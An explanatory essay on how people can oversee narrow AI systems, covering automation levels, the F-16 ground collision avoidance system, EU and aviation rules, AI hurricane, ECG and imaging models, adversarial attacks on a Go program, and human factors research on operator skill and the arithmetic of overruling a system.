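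A veto works only if the operator has time to use it. If a system proposes 120 actions an hour and each takes two minutes to check, one operator would need four hours to check each hour's actions. Most would go through unchecked but still be recorded as allowed by a person.

### Four stages and six levels

The arrangements describe a whole job, but a system may do one part of a job and leave the rest to people. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The paper uses a ten-point scale for the decision stage. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion only if a person approves, at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it, and at level 7 the computer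 acts first and informs the person afterwards.

With the eye screener, a person takes the photographs with help from the quality check, so the first stage is partly automated. The program does all of the analysis. It also makes most of the decision, because its result normally settles whether the patient needs a specialist. In the last stage, a person books the appointment. Staff can therefore fix a bad photograph, but they can't fix a bad analysis of a good one.

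Morris and colleagues, whose grid of performance and generality appeared earlier, also propose six levels of autonomy. At level 0 a person does everything. The AI is a tool at level 1, a consultant at level 2, a collaborator at level 3, an expert that leads the work at level 4, and a fully autonomous agent at level 5. They say their scale describes how people and AI interact, whereas older scales measure how much control the designer gives the computer. They also list typical risks for the levels, such as deskilling when the AI is a tool and too much trust when it is a consultant.

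The scale suits chatbots better than narrow systems. In 2023, Morris and colleagues listed level 5 as not yet reached and expected it to need a very capable general AI, yet the eye screener had been working without a doctor's review since 2018. The screener is hardly an "agent", but it isn't a tool under full human control either. The four stages describe it more accurately because they don't require one label for a system that does all of the analysis but doesn't handle booking.

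Morris and colleagues point out that capability makes a level of autonomy possible without making it the right choice, which matters for any system. They add that the higher levels may work well only if the AI can tell when to ask a person for help. The screener's "insufficient quality" result is a simple, fixed version of that ability.

### Recovering an aircraft in the last seconds

Some tasks leave no time for review. A fighter pilot in a hard turn can lose consciousness as blood drains from the brain, and a pilot in cloud can lose track of which way is up. In either case, a working aircraft may then fly into the ground. In 2014, the US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over in such cases. Engineers wrote its rules by hand, so a strict definition of AI might exclude it, but it is one of the clearest examples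 of a narrow system that acts alone.

*Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)* (Suplisson, 2015) explains when the system can take control from the pilot. The system keeps predicting the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began, and compares this path with a digital map of the terrain plus a safety margin. It then calculates the "time available", the number of seconds left before a recovery would come too late. If this falls below 1.5 seconds, the system can take control. It rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity, until the aircraft is clear, then returns control to the pilot.

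Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes one such rescue. A student pilot passed out in a turn of more than 8 g, and the jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet. The instructor, in another aircraft, repeatedly radioed the student to recover. Less than four seconds before impact, the jet rolled upright and climbed. The instructor could not tell whether the student or the system had recovered the jet until they watched the cockpit recording after the flight.

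The designers of Auto GCAS ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and avoiding the ground third. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and it saves nobody when it is off. Earlier systems only gave warnings, and Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, report that pilots quickly learned to ignore the excessive false ones. Suplisson reports that decades of training and warning systems had produced no statistically significant change in the rate of ground collisions among US fighters.

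The 1.5-second limit comes from flight tests in 1997. Test pilots flew towards the ground and set off an automatic recovery at the lowest point where they still felt comfortable. They repeated this from lower and lower altitudes and rated their anxiety each time. At 1.5 seconds, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so waiting until then preserves the pilot's authority. The limit applies to the F-16, and Suplisson says that transport aircraft and bombers would need their own tests. They would also need other manoeuvres, because they can't climb steeply enough to clear a mountain at the last moment.

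The first rule sometimes requires the system to do nothing. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which documents an open-source version, gives the example of the software disabling itself when it can't verify an orientation sensor, because it might otherwise steer the aircraft into the ground. This is sensible when the pilot is awake and flying, but it leaves an unconscious pilot with no protection.

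The pilot can also overrule the system, using an override function that Lockheed Martin, the F-16's maker, mentions on its page *Auto GCAS*. How far an override should go is disputed. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, recounts that one test team first let pilots override the system in every case, because pilots insisted on final authority, but changed its mind after extensive testing and talks with F-22 test pilots. One argument against a full override is that a disoriented pilot may feel certain the aircraft is level and fight the manoeuvre that would save it.

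Since the pilot can't review the decision in 1.5 seconds, supervision has to happen earlier. Two arrowheads on the pilot's display move toward each other as the aircraft nears the point of recovery. For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots, who said the arrowheads helped them anticipate the system. The pilots trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. The researchers also worry that pilots might fly closer to the ground if they can see exactly how much room is left and believe the system will always save them.

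*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page by the Air Force Research Laboratory, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. This is good evidence that the system works when it acts, but calculating a success rate would also require counting the crashes it should have prevented and didn't.

### What authorities ask of the operator

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

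These high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed uses, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, sorts AI by how much humans are involved. At Level 0, AI gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. At Level 1 it assists a person, and at Level 2 it takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight. At Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. If these levels covered military aircraft, Auto GCAS would arguably be at Level 2 when the pilot is alert and at Level 3 when the pilot is unconscious.

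EASA's first guidance covered Levels 1 and 2. A later concept paper, EASA (2026), proposed extending it to Level 3, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent, and was open for comment until August 12, 2026. The concept paper is separate from the rules EASA is drafting in response to the AI Act. EASA proposed a first set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. They cover technical assurance, human factors and ethics, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), which also describes scope for controlled experiments with AI in lower-risk areas.

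Nuclear regulators are at an earlier stage. Those of the UK, Canada and the United States published a joint paper in September 2024 on what developers should consider, and the UK regulator then commissioned a report from Adelard. The report says operators may have to act as "intelligent supervisors" who diagnose faults in the AI as they emerge. It recommends analysing the whole system around the AI, including the people, before the AI component. It also notes that many proposed uses are in design and maintenance, where checking the output may be more feasible than during reactor operation.

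### Overseeing an analysis one cannot repeat

Article 14 doesn't require the overseer to be able to reproduce the system's analysis, and parts of what it does require are realistic. A radiologist can learn from trial data how often the mammogram program is wrong and on which patients, without knowing how it calculates a score. The radiologist can also notice that the scanner is new, and can switch the program off.

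The power to overrule a single result is harder to use well. Suppose the program is right in 95% of cases and the radiologist, working alone, in 90%, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree in 14% of all cases, with the program right in 9.5% and the radiologist in 4.5%, so a radiologist who overruled every disagreement would be wrong about twice as often as right. If the two tend to miss the same cancers, an even larger share of those decisions would be wrong. Knowing about automation bias doesn't change these odds, and could lead to more errors if it made the radiologist overrule more often without better grounds.

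Better grounds for overruling the program usually come from information it lacks. The radiologist may know that the patient had surgery on that breast, or that the technician mixed up two files, and can then overrule the program without repeating its analysis. When both have only the image, a human check may add little. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%, judged by the same grading scale as the screener. Those studies had different patients, so they don't prove that the screener is better, but they give little support for letting a doctor overrule it by eye.

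Another option is to monitor the error rate instead of checking each result. A practice could have a specialist reread some of the photographs the screener cleared. Suppose the screener gives 400 clear results a year and the specialist rereads one in ten. If the patients resemble those in the trial, the specialist will find about two missed cases. If the screener became twice as likely to miss disease, the number would rise to three or four, which could easily be chance. One practice therefore can't tell whether its screener has got worse. It would have to pool its results with those of many others, and only the manufacturer or a regulator can organise that.

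## Tests against human experts: where narrow systems do better, and where they fail

A narrow system can outperform a human analyst by working faster, handling more cases, following the consequences of a choice further, or using signals that people can't perceive. How well an operator can check the result depends on which of these advantages the system has.

### Speed and volume

If a system's only advantage is speed, the operator can check an answer by working through the same case, as long as the answer is still useful when they finish. But an F-16 pilot can review an automatic recovery only after landing.

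When a system handles more cases than anyone could read, the operator can check a random sample. If the operator rereads 300 cases and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, because a system that was wrong 1% of the time would handle 300 cases without a mistake only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). The sample doesn't show which of the other cases are wrong, and it is useless if the operator can't recognise an error.

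AI weather models produce forecasts faster than human forecasters, and produce more of them. Traditional models solve the physical equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. AI models instead apply relationships learned from decades of past weather, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a hurricane model trained on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms. The model produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute on a single specialised chip. It generated 50 scenarios at a time in 2025 and 1,000 for each storm in 2026.

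Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center issue a new forecast every six hours. Reading 1,000 scenarios at one a minute would take them nearly 17 hours, so they need summaries, such as the share of scenarios in which hurricane-force winds reach a particular town. But within five days, anyone can check the forecast by measuring the distance between the storm's predicted and actual positions. That is too late to correct the forecast, but much sooner than a radiologist learns of a missed cancer.

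Google DeepMind found that its model's three-day forecasts for storms from 2023 and 2024 were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain it put at roughly a decade of normal progress. Live seasons are a stricter test, because nobody knows the outcome when the model runs. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with the official US forecasts for 2025. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) gives figures for 2026 up to September 6. "Track" is the path of the storm's centre, and "intensity" is its maximum wind speed.

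| Season and region | Track | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, Atlantic | Model slightly better from 12 to 72 hours ahead | About level, with official forecasts ahead at 12 and 96 hours |
| 2025, eastern Pacific | Model better from 48 to 120 hours ahead | Official forecasts among the best at every range; model behind specialised hurricane models after 48 hours |
| 2026 to September 6, Atlantic and Pacific | Model better by up to 30% at five days | About level |

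The lead in track forecasts is convincing because it has lasted two seasons. In October, Lowry (2026) reported in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that it was continuing in both oceans. The 2026 intensity result is weaker evidence, at least for the Atlantic. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists ten named Atlantic storms. Only Isaias became a hurricane, in October, so the Atlantic figures up to September 6 include no hurricanes. The Pacific was much busier.

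The people who evaluated the forecasts are not fully independent of DeepMind. James Franklin, the former National Hurricane Center branch chief who compiled the 2026 figures, co-authored DeepMind's paper in *Nature*, as did Cangialosi and Martinez. But the error is simply the distance between two points, which other people can recalculate.

The official forecasters consult the AI models along with many others, so the comparison is not between a machine and unaided people. They also deliberately give up some accuracy for consistency, because it is hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that shifts a lot every six hours. According to Lowry, when Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in 2026, DeepMind's model had much lower track errors than the official forecast, but at first its predictions shifted far more.

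Forecasters can also check an AI model before the storm arrives by comparing it with physics-based models, which tend to make different errors. With Isaias, this check would have been misleading. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall in Florida to within a few hours, while the main European and American physics-based systems put landfall too far west and at least a day too late. A forecaster could have concluded from the disagreement that at least one model was wrong, but could not have known which one.

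### Depth of search

A chess engine works by looking ahead. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so four moves by each side can be played in roughly 650 billion ways (30 to the eighth power). Engines discard most of these early and concentrate on promising lines. IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second in 1997, and modern engines evaluate positions far better than it did.

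A chess engine reports its chosen move, a score and the sequence of play it expects. If it recommends sacrificing a queen to force checkmate in four moves, a competent player can check the sacrifice fairly easily, even though finding it is hard. The player can set up the board and try each of the opponent's defences. There may be only a handful, since most of the engine's work went into lines that failed.

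Many recommendations have no such short proof. An engine may rate one quiet move above another by a fifth of a pawn because of small advantages that appear 20 moves later. The player can run the engine for longer or try a different one, but both checks rely on machines. In endings with seven or fewer pieces, computers have worked out the correct result of every position, and some wins take more than 500 moves. Another program can verify each move, but no grandmaster could explain why the early ones are necessary.

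AlphaFold also finds one answer among a huge number of possibilities, the shapes that a protein chain could in principle fold into, but it doesn't examine them one by one. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how the program compares a protein with its evolutionary relatives. If two links in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded shape. The program combines such clues with patterns from known structures, proposes a shape and refines it several times.

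AlphaFold's main test was a blind contest in 2020. Entrants predicted protein structures that laboratories had determined but not yet published, so the program couldn't have memorised the answers. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, and the next best entry's was 2.8.

A biologist can check a prediction in the laboratory, for example by crystallising the protein and scattering X-rays off it. This can take months or years, so nobody will do it for most of the more than 200 million structures in AlphaFold's public database. One quicker, partial check is to alter an amino acid that the model places at an important contact and see whether the protein stops working. AlphaFold also gives a confidence score for each part of the chain, which helps biologists decide what to test, but the score comes from the same program and could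 share its mistakes.

### Signals people cannot perceive

Franklin told Michigan Public (2025) that AI hurricane models pick out relationships "in very subtle ways that a person could not extract". DeepMind's model uses data with a resolution of 28 kilometres, much coarser than forecasters had thought necessary for predicting intensity, and it is still unclear why the model succeeds.

The clearest medical example is the electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Doctors use it to find irregular rhythms and signs of a heart attack, but it doesn't measure how strongly the heart pumps. For that they use an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that shows the ejection fraction, the share of blood in the main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. A healthy ejection fraction is above about 50%.

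Attia, Kapa and colleagues (2019), in *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram*, trained a network to detect an ejection fraction of 35% or lower from the ECG alone. They used paired ECGs and echocardiograms from 44,959 Mayo Clinic patients. The network received each ECG as a series of voltages, and the paired echocardiogram supplied the label. Cardiologists did not have to specify which features of the trace the network should use.

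On 52,870 other patients, the network found 86% of those with weak pumping and correctly cleared 86% of the rest. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.93, which means that a random patient with the condition will get a higher score than a random patient without it 93% of the time. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

Networks can also detect personal characteristics that doctors had not known were visible in medical images. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, trained a network on photographs of the retina from 284,335 patients. It could predict a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.97. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues report in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) that networks could predict patients' self-reported race, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays and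 0.81 on mammograms. The researchers found no simple explanation. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and breast density with 0.61. The networks still did well on images filtered so heavily that a person couldn't tell they were X-rays.

A clinician can't confirm such a reading by looking again, because there may be no single feature to find. The evidence can be a combination of many faint differences, each of which also occurs in healthy people. Developers often produce heat maps showing which parts of an image most affected the output. A heat map might direct an eye doctor to the blood vessels, but the doctor wouldn't know what about them suggests that the patient is male.

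The clinician can get the patient's sex from medical records, though, and the ejection fraction from an echocardiogram. In EAGLE, a US trial of the ECG network, clinicians whose patients had positive results got an email suggesting an echocardiogram, as *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* describes. They got reminders if they neither ordered one nor gave a reason for declining.

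Randomised trials have now tested whether this helps to find patients. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combined three trials with 37,467 participants in the United States, Taiwan and Nigeria. Doctors who received the network's results made 36% more new diagnoses (95% confidence interval 12% to 64%), or about one extra diagnosis for every 204 people screened. In the two trials where doctors decided whom to refer, total referrals for echocardiograms hardly changed.

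Ahmed and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence for this result as high in their text but low in their table. The low rating seems more reasonable, because the clinicians knew which patients had been screened and the Nigerian trial combined the ECG with a digital stethoscope. None of the trials has shown that the extra diagnoses lead to fewer deaths.

Most alarms are false, at least when they are raised. Echocardiograms confirmed weak pumping in about 20% of flagged patients in the US trial. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 34% for the Taiwanese trial. But Attia and colleagues found that people with a positive ECG result and a normal echocardiogram were about four times as likely to develop weak pumping later as people with two normal results. Some of these false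 alarms may therefore be early warnings, but clinicians can't tell which ones, even with an echocardiogram.

### Failures behind a high average

KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, beats every human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program solely to defeat it. This attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, though amateurs can beat the attacker. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo wrongly evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it.

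People can learn this strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, with no computer help during play. The weakness had not shown up in KataGo's record because ordinary opponents have no reason to play so strangely.

Repairs have helped only partly. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three: training KataGo on hand-made examples of the trap, training it against a succession of new attackers, and replacing its network with one of a different design. Some of the repaired programs resisted the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring. If repairs are this hard in a game with fixed rules and unlimited practice, developers of medical software can't assume that retraining on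 a known failure will remove it.

An operator might catch this error. A decent amateur looking at the board would see that the ring was in danger, even though they could never match KataGo's play elsewhere. So a person who is weaker overall can still be a useful check, provided people can see the system's mistakes.

Medical image models can fail less visibly by relying on a shortcut, a feature that goes along with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used about 158,000 X-rays from three US hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, but in only about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Networks could tell which of these two systems an image came from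 with more than 99.9% accuracy, partly from the metal markers that technicians place in the corner to show left and right.

A pneumonia network trained on images from Mount Sinai and a second hospital system had an AUC of 0.93 on new images from those two systems. Knowing which hospital an image came from was almost enough to do well on this test. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai image above all the others, regardless of what the lungs showed, had an AUC of 0.86. At a third hospital system, where this shortcut no longer worked, the network's AUC was 0.82.

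Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested a shortcut more directly in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*. Doctors often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before removing it, so ink is more common in pictures of melanoma. The researchers gave an approved melanoma program photographs of harmless moles with and without ink. It classified 84% of the unmarked moles as harmless, but only 46% of the marked ones.

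A doctor can notice ink, and a clinic can tell its staff to take the photograph before drawing on the skin. But differences in how two scanners process an image may be invisible. Race could also act as an invisible shortcut. If a disease is more common in one group in the training data, a network that can detect race might raise the score for everyone in that group. A radiologist could not tell this from the image, so a hospital would have to compare error rates between groups.

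Outsiders can find such weaknesses by testing a system on new patients, but they often can't get access to it. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues, 2026) cites an attempt to compare 51 published ECG models for detecting weak pumping of the heart, of which only 4 were available for independent testing. Those four had AUCs from 0.83 to 0.93 and did worse on patients with atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm.

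### Specialised and general systems in 2026

General models are now strong at many tasks, so a hospital or weather service might ask whether it still needs specialised ones. Recent comparisons in cardiology and meteorology favour systems that have some breadth but stay within a single field.

In cardiology, the broader competitors are ECG foundation models, which developers train on large numbers of ECGs (more than ten million in one case) and then adapt to particular tasks. Bollmann and colleagues report that, across 11 datasets, one such model detected weak pumping with an AUC of 0.926, against 0.917 for a model trained in the conventional way with labels. The foundation model therefore ranked about nine more pairs of patients correctly in every thousand, a difference few clinicians would notice. The gap was larger when there were fewer labelled examples. In another comparison, the broadly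 trained model reached 0.949 on outside data, while the same type of network trained from scratch reached 0.894. A small hospital with few echocardiograms of its own would have most to gain from the broader model. But the randomised trials all tested older, task-specific models, and nobody has yet run a comparable trial of a foundation model for this purpose.

Breadth has both helped and hurt AI hurricane forecasts. DeepMind's model, trained on both global weather and hurricane records, beats physics-based models built only for hurricanes on most measures. The European weather centre (ECMWF) has an AI model that forecasts weather worldwide. It predicted storm tracks well in 2025, but its intensity forecasts were worse than a guess based on past averages. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* describes a specialised second system, since added,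 that learns the main model's typical errors and adjusts its output. In tests on 2025 storms, this cut the intensity error to about a third of its previous level, according to Lowry. In the 2026 season, up to early September, the best intensity forecasts came from a method that combines several models and corrects their known biases, rather than from either AI model.

All of these systems are narrow. An ECG foundation model can't read a mammogram, and neither comparison included a general model, the kind that can write software and answer legal questions. General models have made striking progress in mathematics, but visual perception was their main weakness in Humanity's First Exam, so their success in mathematics is a poor guide to how well they interpret images. An organisation may be able to use both kinds together. DeepMind has released its weather models for anyone to use, and a general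 model could run one and explain the output. The forecast would be as good as the specialised model's, but the operator would also have to check the explanation.

### Chosen cases and missing operators

Accuracy figures also depend on which cases the testers count. Bollmann and colleagues describe a test of an approved ECG program on 16,000 recordings from four US health systems. The testers had excluded patients with pacemakers, and the program couldn't process 2,040 of the recordings, mostly because of their format. Among the rest, it found 84.5% of the people whose hearts pumped weakly. When the testers included the unusable recordings, the figure fell to 76.5%. It might be lower still at a clinic with older ECG machines.

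These tests also measure the program alone, with no clinician deciding what to do about the result. In both the US and the Taiwanese trial, roughly half of the flagged patients had no follow-up examination. Suppose a program flags 85 of 100 people with weak hearts, and their doctors follow up half of the alerts at random. Only about 42 of the 100 will get a diagnosis this way, although the measured sensitivity is still 85%. In practice, doctors won't choose at random. If they can tell which alerts matter, they will miss fewer patients, but if they dismiss the ones where the ECG looks normal to them, they may miss the patients that only the program could find.

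## What human factors theory predicts for the operator

Human factors researchers expect operators to become less able to step in as a system improves, because they have less practice and less reason to pay attention. Researchers were making predictions about operators decades before hospitals had programs that could read mammograms, and most of those predictions are discouraging. A program's accuracy in tests does not show how well its operator will perform after years of working with it.

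### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial plant can make the operator's job harder. The argument runs as follows:

1. Designers who consider people unreliable automate everything they can. The operator keeps whatever the designers couldn't work out how to automate, which often includes handling emergencies.
2. Taking over by hand requires skill. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and it settles smoothly. Inexperienced operators overshoot, and the process swings back and forth around the target.
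3. These skills fade without practice. An expert who has only watched for years may overshoot like a beginner, and then can't tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own corrections.
4. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people easily recall only what they use often. New operators may never acquire it, since people learn this kind of thing by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were living off the skills of people who had once run them by hand.
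5. Operators have to take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual at a time when automation has left them with less.

Besides losing skill, operators have trouble monitoring. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

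The owners installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, using more information in less time. Even an alert and skilled operator therefore can't check those decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough to make a decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to reject the computer's. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", and a radiologist faces it when a normal-looking image gets a high score.

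Other parts of the argument apply less well to the radiologist. Operators in manually run plants arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who suddenly has to take over from a computer gets no such preparation. Mammograms are separate cases, so the radiologist has no running process to lose track of and can take as long as the reading requires. The loss of skill and the difficulty of watching for rare events still apply.

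Bainbridge's remedies have drawbacks. Operators could run the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. Similarly, the hospital could have radiologists read some images before seeing the score. Bainbridge also wrote that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if other methods work better. A hospital that applied this rule would have to give up any program that uses signals people can't perceive. The paper's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely get to practise on the real system.

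### Out of the loop

The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty people have taking over from a system they have only been overseeing. In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists. When the program failed, people with low situation awareness were slower to make decisions. The researchers' main explanation was that people had shifted from actively working things out to passively taking in information. The loss of situation awareness also depended on how much control people had kept, which is a reason to have radiologists form an opinion before they see the system's score.

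Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, later generalised from about 30 years of such research. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) describes an "automation conundrum", in which overseers become less likely to notice critical information and take over successfully as a system does more and becomes more reliable. Christopher Wickens's similar "lumberjack effect" is that automation improves routine performance but can make the outcome worse when something unusual happens, much as a taller tree falls harder.

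A more reliable system can be safer even if its operator catches a smaller share of its failures. Suppose a system fails in 1,000 of 100,000 cases and its operator catches 600 of the failures, leaving 400. A more reliable system fails in only 100 cases, but its operator has grown so inattentive that they catch just 10, leaving 90. Fewer than a quarter as many failures get through, even though the operator catches 10% of them rather than 60%. The more reliable system could still do more harm if its remaining failures were much more serious.

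### Endsley's five ironies of AI

Endsley adds five ironies that concern AI in particular:

1. AI is still not very intelligent, so people have to make up for what it lacks.
2. The more intelligent and adaptive it is, the less people understand it. They have to guess from experience how it will behave, and often guess wrong.
3. The more capable it is, the worse people become at compensating for its weaknesses. People who realise they have lost track of a situation usually slow down and look for more information, but they are bad at realising it. Endsley's review of 37 studies found that people's ratings of their own situation awareness had little to do with their measured awareness. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% believed the car's autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported becoming more complacent.
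4. The more intelligent it is, the harder it is to know its limits and biases, and therefore when to use it. People also tend to start from the system's recommendation and look for evidence that supports it.
5. The more naturally it communicates, the harder it is to know when to trust it. A fluent answer can leave out useful clues, such as where the information came from or whether the sources conflict.

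The fifth irony hardly affects a program that returns only a score, but it would affect a general model that wrote a confidently worded paragraph about each mammogram. In this respect, a narrow system is easier to supervise.

The first irony has aged badly. In 2023 Endsley wrote that ChatGPT could only rephrase what was in its database and predict the next words, which is no description of models that prove new theorems. The National Academies committee had listed four limits of AI a year earlier, and they have fared differently:

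- **No model of causation.** The committee reasoned that pattern recognition, without an understanding of cause and effect, could not predict future events. But Google DeepMind's hurricane model, which relies on patterns in past weather, predicts storm tracks better than the official forecasts. Progress has overtaken this limit as a general claim about prediction, though a mammogram program still has no idea what causes a tumour.
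- **Perceptual limitations.** Progress has overtaken the part about language. Vision has improved, but it was still the main source of errors for the general models in Humanity's First Exam.
- **Brittleness outside the training data.** General models now handle many problems that are new to them. Narrow systems remain brittle, as the pneumonia network was when it met X-rays from another hospital.
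- **Hidden biases.** This limit still stands for both kinds of system.

Each of Endsley's other four ironies becomes worse as AI becomes more capable or more fluent, though progress does change how often the operator has to step in.

### What is new about learned systems

Learned narrow systems seem to differ from older automation in four ways, although autopilots already had some version of each problem: nobody can read the learned systems' rules, their limits come from their training data, retraining changes how they behave, and their answers can go beyond the operator's own analysis.

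An autopilot has rules that an engineer can read, whereas a neural network has millions of numbers. But pilots rarely read an autopilot's code, and the National Academies committee notes that even people with long experience of automation often don't fully understand it. Pilots of Boeing's 737 MAX did not know about software that could push the aircraft's nose down, as Hollnagel and Dekker recount in *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (2024). In the cockpit, hidden rules are little more help to a pilot than no rules. Afterwards, though, an engineer can trace an autopilot's action to a particular rule, correct it and explain it to pilots, which nobody can do reliably with a neural network.

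Autopilots also fail outside the conditions their designers planned for, but designers can usually write down many of those conditions, such as a range of speeds. A learned system's limits depend on which examples were in its training data, and possibly on features that nobody has thought of. KataGo's developers didn't know that it misjudges large rings of stones, so they couldn't have warned Go players in a manual. This is probably the most important new difficulty for operators, because even those who are well trained won't know from their training when to be suspicious.

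Airlines have always had to cope with software updates, but engineers can list the rules they changed in an autopilot. Retraining a network can alter its answers to any case, though the developers of some learned systems, including the eye screener, lock them before use. Suppose an old version of the mammogram program makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and a new version makes 40, of which 25 are in cases the old version got right. Although the new version makes fewer errors, a radiologist who had learned to recognise the old ones would be prepared for only 15 of the 40.

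Finally, in 1983 Bainbridge had already described computers whose decisions operators could not check, but designers could specify those decisions completely. An engineer with enough time could compare the computer's output with the specification. There is no specification for which electrocardiograms indicate a weak heart, so the only way to check a learned system's answer is to measure how strongly the heart pumps. Learned systems therefore change the operator's position less than that of the engineers, instructors and investigators the operator relies on.

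### How good an operator must be to overrule a system

Simple arithmetic shows how demanding the "impossible task" is. Suppose each case has two possible answers, the system is right 95% of the time, the operator alone is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. With only two answers, they disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other wrong. In 10,000 cases:

- the system is right and the operator wrong in 0.95 × 0.15 × 10,000 = 1,425 cases
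- the operator is right and the system wrong in 0.05 × 0.85 × 10,000 = 425 cases

They disagree in 1,850 cases, and the system is right in 77% of those (1,425 ÷ 1,850).

The operator can choose which disagreements to act on. Let c be the share of the 425 system errors that the operator catches, and f the share of the 1,425 correct answers that the operator overturns. Overruling removes 425c errors and adds 1,425f, so it improves accuracy only if c ÷ f is greater than 1,425 ÷ 425, or about 3.4. An operator who catches half of the errors must overturn fewer than 15% of the correct answers.

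If the operator alone is right only 55% of the time, the system is right and the operator wrong in 0.95 × 0.45 × 10,000 = 4,275 cases, and the reverse is true in 0.05 × 0.55 × 10,000 = 275. The required ratio rises to about 15.5. Even if this operator catches half of the system's errors, overturning more than about 3% of its correct answers does net harm.

In general, the required ratio is the system's odds of being right divided by the operator's odds. An accuracy of 95% gives odds of 19 to 1, 85% gives about 5.7 to 1, and 55% gives about 1.2 to 1. A better system or a less skilled operator raises the ratio, and Bainbridge's argument predicts that improving the system will make the operator less skilled.

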